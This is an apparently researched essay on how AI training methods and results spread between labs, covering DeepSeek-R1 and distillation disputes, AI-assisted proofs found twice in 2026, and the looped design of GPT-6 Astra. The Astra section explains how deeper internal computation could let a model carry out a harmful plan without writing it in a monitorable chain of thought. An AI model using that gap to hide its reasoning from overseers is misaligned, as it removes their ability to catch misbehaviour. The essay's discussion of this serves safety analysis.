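One experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* would be strong evidence of independent discovery if DeepSeek ran it before o1 appeared, but its date is unclear. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version solved 7.9%. The paper can be read as saying that the experiment came before o1. But the experiment's stated purpose was to test a model that could not have been trained on o1's reasoning, which only requires the original model to be older than o1.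 DeepSeek also reports the model's score on the 2025 exam, so it must have done at least some of the testing after o1's release.

DeepSeek's failures are better evidence that it had to work out the method itself. Its researchers tried having a second model judge each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching continuations much as AlphaGo explores possible moves, but there were too many continuations for this to work well in training. Their early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters also failed. A company that had stolen OpenAI's method could have skipped most of this, unless that method included the same techniques.

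OpenAI had nevertheless made the search much shorter by telling everyone that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and that the results kept improving with scale. DeepSeek's managers could also approve a large training run with much less fear of wasting the money.

Other groups also moved quickly. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 50% of the AIME problems. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) cites a 2024 report by Yingqian Min and colleagues on reproducing "slow-thinking" models, a term some researchers used for systems like o1. So many attempts within a few months suggest that the announcement prompted at least some of them.

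The timing could also be similar because the method needs a strong model to start from, and several companies got one at around the same time. DeepSeek released its own, V3, only in December 2024. If reinforcement learning starts to work once models reach a certain level, groups that never communicated would still succeed within months of each other.

The training took little time or money. R1-Zero needed 512 chips for about eight days, and R1 took about three days more. DeepSeek puts the total at $294,000, including the preparation of examples, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This leaves out the cost of V3-Base and of the experiments that failed. A company that already had a good base model could therefore spend nearly all of the four months on research and still finish in time.

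After DeepSeek published its recipe, others needed even less time. Jiayi Pan and colleagues released TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1-Zero, in January 2025, the same month R1 appeared (listed in *QwenLong-L1*, 2025).

Most plausibly, DeepSeek had some of the ideas before o1, learned from OpenAI which of them to pursue, and worked out the recipe by experiment. OpenAI's secrecy about the recipe probably delayed DeepSeek by some weeks or months of failed attempts. It would have been harder to hide that such a model was possible, since OpenAI wanted to sell o1 and customers could see that it reasoned before answering.

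### The distillation dispute

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had proof that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, Fortune (2025) reported. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said instead that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work.

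DeepSeek answered part of the accusation when it revised its paper for peer review. It said it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and electronic books, and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that some of these pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Any company that collects text from the web now faces the same problem.

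Those answers probably did not include o1's. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so even a customer who copied every answer would have had only summaries of that reasoning to train on. The main evidence against distillation as an explanation of R1's reasoning is R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length using only feedback on whether its answers were right or wrong. Readers have to take DeepSeek's word for what went into its training run, but others can test the method by trying it.

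Chen's remark and OpenAI's accusation may both be true, because DeepSeek could have found the training method independently and still have used text from OpenAI's models to improve V3 or polish R1's style.

Distillation is effective enough for accusations of it to matter. DeepSeek compared it with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model solved 47% of the AIME problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on 800,000 examples from R1. A company with a small model and access to a stronger one may get better results by training on the stronger model's answers than by using the method that produced the stronger model.

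R1 also weakened OpenAI's reason for hiding o1's reasoning. R1 shows its full chain of thought, and anyone can download it. From January 2025, a company could use the model to generate as many long chains of thought for training as its computing budget allowed, without breaking OpenAI's rules.

Anthropic made a more specific accusation a year later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accuses them of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, but acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use on their own models.

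*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures as more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, though Anthropic says DeepSeek's exchanges were aimed at Claude's reasoning. Even 150,000 exchanges could be enough to matter, since that is almost a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models.

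These claims don't show how DeepSeek made R1. They concern Claude rather than o1, and Anthropic published them thirteen months after R1's release. Anthropic also competes with all three companies. But if its figures are right, Chinese developers that could train reasoning models on their own still found it worthwhile to collect a competitor's outputs on a large scale.

### What a company's own methods are worth

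The value of keeping methods secret depends on how much they contribute to a model's performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the contribution of methods from that of computing power. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For a model with score y and training compute c, they fitted this equation:

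ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(c) + period effect + company effect + remainder

With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would score about 69%. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. The company effect is what one developer consistently achieves beyond that, and the rest is specific to each model. Each effect has an equivalent in compute. For example, the latest period has an effect of 0.69 compared with the earliest, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

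At the top of the field, compute mattered far more than methods. The best model at the start of the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. According to the equation, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than the actual 55 points. Shared progress added about a quarter as much as compute, and the company effect added about a tenth as much. GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicted for an OpenAI model of its size.

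Methods mattered more for small models. Between early 2023 and the end of the sample, the compute major developers needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to this drop. Company effects varied widely, and by this measure DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

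These company effects are only a rough guide to the value of secrets. Mertens and colleagues count good training data, skilled engineering and access to a teacher model as part of a company's "secret sauce", and a company can have all of these without knowing anything its rivals don't. They also calculate compute from a model's own size and training data, so a small model that learned from a much larger one looks very efficient because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

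The estimates are weakest for the companies that guard their methods most closely. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, so the researchers relied on one website's guesses. OpenAI's estimated company effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute of a small developer, but a rough 95% range runs from a fifth of the compute to more than 500 times as much. The data therefore don't show whether OpenAI had any advantage in methods.

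Differences within a company were large too. After allowing for compute and release date, the most efficient tenth of major developers' models made at least 41 times better use of compute than the least efficient tenth. Evidently, a company either can't apply its best methods to every model or discovers new ones along the way. The analysis can't distinguish such discoveries from luck because it assigns each company a single fixed effect.

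The study also leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they added back the ten excluded models, including o1, compute explained less of the progress among the top models, though still most of it.

R1 gives a better idea of how much one new method can improve a model, because DeepSeek built both R1 and V3 on the same base model. V3, trained in the ordinary way, solved 39% of the AIME problems, and R1 solved 80%. Some of that gain comes from R1's much longer answers, which cost more to produce. But length alone is not enough to produce such a gain. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1's gain was concentrated in subjects with checkable answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, R1 scored 90.8% and V3 88.5%.

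So OpenAI's method gave it a lead of only about four months, although the method was worth more, at least for mathematics, than most of the company effects in the study. Mertens and colleagues expect that no company or country can stay ahead for long without better access to computing power. This is consistent with Amodei's argument that the United States should worry about chips before stolen algorithms.

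### Why a short lag does not mean a short-lived secret

The length of OpenAI's lead depends on which dates one compares. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI published o1's first scores, but only about a month after the December version it matched. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had already scored higher on AIME than o1-preview, the first version OpenAI released to the public. If the 2023 press reports about Q* described an early form of o1, OpenAI had been ahead for more than a year when R1 came out.

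None of these periods measures how long OpenAI's recipe stayed secret. DeepSeek published a recipe that produces similar scores, but OpenAI has not confirmed that its own is the same, so OpenAI's recipe may still have been secret after competitors caught up. A competitor can also match a score without discovering anything, by using more chips or by distilling the leader's model.

A gap in scores can also remain after a leak. Suppose a competitor learns all of the leader's methods but has only a tenth of the computing power. By the equation above, it would score about 51% on a test where the leader scores 70%. Anyone judging by the scores alone would wrongly conclude that the leader's methods were still secret.

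The date when a company publishes a model's weights shows only that it had the method by then, which further complicates comparisons between closed models and those with public weights. A laboratory that keeps both its model and its method private never appears in these comparisons, even if it caught up first.

The right measure depends on why someone wants secrecy. A company checking whether its security works needs to know whether competitors are using its method, and test scores are a poor way to find out. The performance lag matters more to someone worried about misuse, because a model that reached the same ability by a different method would be just as dangerous.

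## Results found twice with the help of AI in 2026

In July 2026 two groups of cryptographers put the same open question to the same OpenAI model and submitted nearly identical proofs about three hours apart. The groups accepted that they had worked independently, and they merged their papers. In September a mathematician at New York University and another at Anthropic announced a result about the equations of fluid motion. About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a more famous one. The two mathematicians had typed their drafts into an OpenAI tool, and people outside the company have no good way to check whether those drafts helped OpenAI.

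### Two proofs in one day

Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Unclonable encryption uses this fact to stop an attacker from splitting an encrypted message between two accomplices so that both can read it once they learn the key. If the message is a single bit, both accomplices can always get it right half the time, because the attacker can send everything to one and let the other guess. Cryptographers wanted an efficient scheme that kept the accomplices' success rate almost exactly that low. Earlier schemes were too slow, less secure or dependent on extra assumptions.

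The new scheme sends the bit as n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. For each qubit, the key names one of three measurements or tells the recipient to skip it. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the recipient multiplies the results. A product of +1 means 0, and −1 means 1. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, prove that the chance of both accomplices reading the bit is at most

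1/2 + 1/2 · √(2^n / (4^n − 1))

With 20 qubits, this is about 50.05%.

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), both heard the question at a research institute in Berkeley that month, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. This time he gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. He let the model work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it. *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) reports that the first few rounds produced only weak bounds. Ragavan pushed for a simpler kind of argument, and the model found a complete proof in the sixth round.

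Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, running the same model inside a UCLA system that helps AI models propose and criticise solutions. They submitted their paper at 10:35 on a Thursday morning, and Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Ragavan had sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin. Lin heard about Sahai and Ananth's proof in a meeting with Ananth, who was his adviser, and put the authors in touch before either paper was public.

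Ragavan described the two constructions and proofs as "essentially identical". They differed substantially only in the proof of one intermediate step. Going by Clancy's review, such a close match in the details is unusual.

The shared model is one likely reason for the overlap, but the groups had other things in common. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several colleagues had published a very similar scheme earlier in the year, with far fewer possible keys. Ananth remembered it only shortly before posting his paper. A third group, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, was independently studying a family of schemes that included the new one. Broadbent told Scientific American that the new scheme was, in hindsight, "an obvious thing to look into".

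The three authors' joint paper includes both versions of the step that differed. They also released a proof of the scheme's security, but not its efficiency, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Broadbent and another specialist, Andrea Coladangelo, found the results convincing, though neither original paper had gone through peer review when they commented.

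### What a shared model does to the odds

Ananth says that when someone now mentions an open problem, people first check whether GPT can solve it. This makes it less realistic to treat rival groups as independent. Suppose five groups each have a 20% chance of solving a problem. If they work independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, and if a given group succeeds, there is a 59% chance that at least one other does too. Now suppose all five use the same model, which can solve the problem either for all of them or for none. The chance that anyone succeeds drops to 20%, but if one group succeeds, the other four do too.

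Real cases fall between these extremes, since users steer their models differently. A shared model also affects timing, because when a company releases a stronger version, thousands of people can return to their unsolved problems in the same week. Someone who easily gets a valuable result from a public model should therefore assume that others will soon have it. We can't tell from the cryptographers' case how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other groups gave the model the same question and got nothing useful.

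### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The prize rules allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction.

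By 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a force that was not smooth. They combined infinitely many flows, each well behaved on its own, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The remaining difficulty was keeping the combined force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic collaborated privately on this problem, using Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other AI tools.

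The table follows Buckmaster's account of the pair's work and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) for the company's.

| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 August | Find blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Finish checking the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems; sets the model to work on all the open ones |
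| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | |
| 5 September | | Its agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI | Finishes checking the proof in Lean; offers a joint announcement |
| 7 September | Publish the Euler result and two related ones just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces the Navier–Stokes result |

OpenAI's agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages, also worked on some easier problems. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. This is formally a stronger result than Buckmaster and Alpöge's, since a force of zero counts as smooth. OpenAI then gave this proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved others there from the remaining problems. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million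 messages, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort. The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was false, but it still led the company to spend millions of dollars on a search, as a true one might have. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to reach the result first (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*).

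### Did the method leak too?

Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI told him that its proof used an outside force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen that approach, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He asked whether OpenAI's model had accessed their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, or had been trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

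OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and said they had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. Removing users' names from data protects their privacy but does little to protect an unpublished proof, because its value is in the idea.

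The next evening OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. If true, this rules out the most worrying possibility, since the pair's breakthrough came within those two months. The statement did not cover Alpöge's prompts or the earlier months of the project, which had lasted most of a year.

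The outside force also has an innocent explanation. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow such a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to its agents, with separate groups for the versions that would prove blowup. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which would normally include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on the two Spanish mathematicians' work. The two teams could therefore have had the same starting point without a leak.

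OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly. An outside account supports this for the Euler equations. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) groups Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof with work that uses an external force, and describes the unforced proof as a separate construction that repeatedly adds small oscillations and corrections to exact solutions. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Buckmaster believes it followed the approach he and Alpöge had used, while Alpöge thought it looked more like another Euler proof of theirs.

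The two sides also disagree about the credit OpenAI offered. OpenAI says it proposed to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck replied that he could not regard Alpöge as an independent academic after learning that the pair had used Anthropic's models. He apologised for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public, calling the question an "extremely poor choice of words". OpenAI has since acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and says it does not intend to claim the Clay prize.

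### How far anyone has checked the proofs

OpenAI published a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof with the written paper. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement correctly expresses the real problem. To rely on the paper, they also have to check that the code follows the written argument.

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, showed that one lemma in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore probably right, but the Lean check does not establish that the paper's argument for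 it is correct.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had said they had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. The pair also had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

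### Telling a leak from a discovery

Dated logs could resolve some of the questions about OpenAI's proof. The company says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. The prompts would show whether an employee who had heard details of the pair's work had steered the agents towards it. The agents' own messages would show when the main idea first appeared and what the agents had been reading. But neither the prompts nor the messages would show what the model had already learned in training.

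To tell whether the model learned the pair's breakthrough from their sessions, an investigator would need to know which user data went into the model and when. If the latest user data dated from before 15 August, the model could not have learned it that way. One date may not be enough, because OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort. Earlier models, which could also have learned from users, may have produced some of the training data.

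An outside auditor could search the training data for the pair's drafts without making the data or the drafts public. Finding them would prove that the model was trained on them, but not that it needed them to solve the problem. A stronger test would be to give the problem to a version of the model trained without the drafts, but repeating a run with 10,000 agents could cost millions of dollars. If that version failed, the failure might still be due to chance rather than the missing drafts.

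Comparing the proofs takes less work. The same odd notation or unnecessary step in both would be better evidence of copying than a shared good idea, which two capable teams might find independently. Because of Hansen's discovery, an investigator would have to examine OpenAI's Lean code as well as its paper.

Researchers have few legal means of forcing a company to provide such evidence. Im, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that the company writes its own terms of service, which may allow it to keep what users type. Trade-secret law would no longer protect a result if a court decided that typing it into the tool gave up the result's secrecy, as one might. Copyright covers the wording of a draft but not the ideas in it, and patents generally exclude mathematical formulas. Regulators could still act against a company that misled users about privacy.

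Users can't always withdraw what they have shared. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, and that opting out of training does not remove chats that were already eligible. The report covers ChatGPT rather than Codex, but a researcher who starts to worry about a rival only after a breakthrough may face the same problem with other tools.

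### Proofs and training methods

The three-hour gap between the cryptography papers is weak evidence of how long an AI company can keep a training method secret. The cryptographers were answering a question posed in a public talk, and they could check the answer by reading the proof. A model might suggest in minutes that a company should train on easy documents first, but the company would still need expensive training runs to test this. The largest AI companies also have internal models, so they are less likely than two OpenAI customers to get the same suggestion at the same time.

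Large AI companies can keep their research out of each other's tools. University researchers and small companies often can't, because the best models belong to companies they might compete with. If one of them used Codex to work out a cheaper way to train models, the drafts would go to OpenAI, which could use the method immediately and would have no need to publish it. Buckmaster at least learned that OpenAI had a similar result, because OpenAI wanted to publish it and told him two days beforehand.

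## The looped design of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 a news report said that OpenAI had built recurrent depth, the repeated use of the same layers, into GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Researchers also call models with this design looped transformers. Within twelve weeks the Chinese companies SenseTime and Z.ai had released looped models too. They could already have learned the method from research published since 2018. The leak may have given them a reason to trust it, because nobody had publicly shown that looping was worthwhile in a very large model.

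### Running the same layers again

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer changes a long list of numbers and passes it on, and the model picks its next word from the last layer's output. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains looping with a model of four layers. Data pass through layer 1, then layers 2 and 3 three times, then layer 4, so the data get eight layers' worth of processing from a model that stores only four.

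More generally, suppose that p layers come before the loop, k layers are inside it and l layers come after it, and that the model runs the loop d times. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the effective depth as

p + k·d + l

In the example, this is 1 + 2·3 + 1 = 8.

Repeating a layer takes no extra memory for weights, but it takes as much computing as adding a new layer, which could also store new knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues found in 2025 that looped models did about as well on reasoning tasks as ordinary models of the same effective depth, but much worse on memorization, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). The passes also have to run one after another, which slows the model's output, as *InfuseLoop* (2026) points out.

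Published accounts disagree about whether looping saves computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, says that running a whole stack of layers twice almost doubles the computing power needed.

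A rough calculation supports Raschka, at least on computing per word. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a commentator who cites a paper in which running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. If the looped model ran all its layers twice, it would need about as much computing per word as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters. Compared with the 10-trillion-parameter model, it would use 27% less memory but 45% more computing per word. In this example, its total computing would still be lower if it reasoned in more than 31% fewer words.

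Safety researchers worry about looping because companies read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and nobody can reliably read the numbers that pass between its layers. Suppose, as Astral Codex Ten does, that a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write down its intermediate results, which gives a supervisor several chances to notice the plan. A model that could run its 100 layers ten times per word might finish the plan without writing any of it down. An ordinary model with 1,000 layers could do the same, so the danger comes from depth rather than looping, but developers can add passes far more easily than layers.

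### What researchers had already published

In 2016 Alex Graves of DeepMind developed a way for an older kind of network to set the number of steps it ran on each input. Researchers at Google Brain applied the idea to transformers in 2018 and named the result the Universal Transformer. Giannou and colleagues introduced the term "looped transformer" in 2023. *Loop-μP* (2026) recounts that their model had fewer than 13 layers but could imitate a simple computer and run general programs.

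The paper closest to what OpenAI reportedly did is *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, released in February 2025 by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues. It describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can use more computation on a problem by repeating a block of layers instead of generating more text. Two of its eight stored layers come before the loop, four are inside it and two come after it, so 32 passes give an effective depth of 132 layers. The researchers released the weights and the training code.

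OpenAI staff knew about Geiping's paper. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a joint statement on reading models' chains of thought. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* (2026), the researchers cited the paper when they warned that models with this kind of design might not need to put their reasoning into words, and they recommended that developers document any decision to adopt such a design.

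In November 2025, *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) showed how to add loops to a model that had already been through ordinary training, which makes the method much cheaper to try. The paper also lists richer reasoning as a possible advantage of not requiring a model to reason in words, but safety researchers worry about models that reason without words.

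Training a looped model is harder than training an ordinary one, and researchers published several remedies in the summer of 2026. Each layer adds a correction to the data. The corrections from separate layers partly cancel at the start of training, so four times as many layers produce a total only about twice as large. A repeated layer tends to add a similar correction each time, so four passes produce a total about four times as large as one pass does. *Loop-μP*, published in June, therefore divides each correction by the number of passes, rather than by the square root, which works for separate layers. *DeepLoop* (2026), published in July, addresses a related problem, which is that a repeated layer receives training adjustments from every pass at once, and each change then affects every pass.

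These two papers were among many. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) cites work from April, June and August on how much each pass helps, how to supervise training and how to add loops to models that have already been trained.

Companies had also begun to release looped models. ByteDance's Ouro, from 2025, makes four passes. Nanbeige, the AI laboratory of a Chinese recruitment platform, published a 3-billion-parameter model in July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. Its researchers found that more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. Loopie, released the same month, also makes two passes. It has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each word.

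Some outsiders suspected that a leading company was already using the method. *Open Mythos RDT Reuses Layers for Deeper Reasoning* describes code that a programmer had published by May 2026, based on a guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was looped. Anthropic has not confirmed the guess, which may well be wrong.

None of this work settled whether looping was worthwhile in the largest models. For years, researchers had found that extra parameters helped more than extra passes for the same computing power. One 2026 study compared designs with the same effective depth, using the best model size and amount of data for each, and found that more looping made models worse. So a company with a large budget had good reason to spend it on ordinary layers.

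### A single source and OpenAI's reply

The technical claims in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* came from one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to flyingpenguin, a blog whose author sells a tool for auditing AI models. The source said OpenAI had used recurrent depth to train and run the model, but had limited its use to keep the chain of thought readable. The article cited no internal document and traced the technique to academic research published the year before.

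According to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had replied on X by the next morning. He called the reporting confused and said he did not want it to start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said that OpenAI's current best models, including Astra, had a computational depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He thought that models' reasoning would become harder to read anyway, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed about a month later, made similar statements.

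Journalists reported OpenAI's position differently. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) states that OpenAI disputes the report. Kahn, writing in *Fortune*, says that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped design. Kahn's account amounts to OpenAI confirming that Astra has loops, but Pachocki's quoted words are vaguer and would also be true of a model without loops.

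Pachocki's comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 layers for the sake of argument, which would put Astra's effective depth between 60 and 240. An ordinary 200-layer model would fit that range, and so would an 80-layer model that runs 60 of its layers three times, for an effective depth of 200. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes.

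The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Astra's depth might be a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at a much greater depth with little or no extra training, and whether the design would make it natural to add many more passes in the next model. Huginn, a small model, can do the first, using up to 64 passes after training that mostly used far fewer. Pachocki replied that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later, but he didn't give the number of passes or say how much they improved the model.

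Mint's *Caution* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. This may be unrelated to the loops, since a more capable model of any design can do more between one written word and the next.

### Loop-9B and GLM-5.4

SenseTime released the weights and code of SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026. The model has about nine billion parameters and accepts text and images. TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026) reports that the model has 32 layers and runs the middle ones twice, for an effective depth of 56. By the formula above, the loop must contain 24 layers, leaving eight outside it.

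SenseTime says Loop-9B is competitive with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has three times as many parameters, on selected tests of data analysis and agent tasks. A company that chooses its own tests can usually find some on which its model does well. The memory savings are easier to check. A compressed version of the weights takes up about 4.9 gigabytes, and the model can work with very long documents using about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can provide.

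Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice. Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) ("Loop explosion! Chinese team fights back in AI architecture") repeats a claim that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters. In an earlier experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model, Z.ai found that looping significantly improved mathematics and scientific reasoning with about 10% more training compute. The looped version also produced shorter chains of thought.

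The 10% figure suggests that Z.ai added the loops late in training. If it had run a large share of the layers twice from the beginning, the extra compute would normally have been much higher.

These are the developers' own figures, and no independent test had confirmed them. Sina's article also largely promotes another company, FaceMind, which makes looped models for video. It says that a FaceMind model with 94 million parameters beat a 5-billion-parameter rival on 7 measures, but the test had 16 measures, and the FaceMind model did worse on 8 of them.

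| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Passes through the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | Geiping and colleagues | February 2025 | 3.5 billion | About 32 in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | ByteDance | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie | Gao and colleagues | July 2026 | 20 billion | 2 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | Nanbeige | July 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
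| Loop-9B | SenseTime | November 2026 | 9 billion | 2 |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | November 2026 | 750 billion | 2 |

### What the leak added

If the leak caused SenseTime and Z.ai to adopt looping, they must have had time to build their models afterwards. SenseTime had 77 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), and looping makes the nine-billion-parameter Loop-9B take as much computation to train as a model with about 16 billion parameters. Training it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, as much text as Nanbeige used, would take roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 2,000 chips would need about 38 days.

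A company with its data and software ready could therefore have started after the report and finished in time, though it would have had to rush the experiments and the final stages of training. Z.ai had 83 days and could have done it more easily if it only added loops to an existing model. The dates don't rule out that the report prompted the two companies' work, but neither SenseTime nor Z.ai is known to have said it did.

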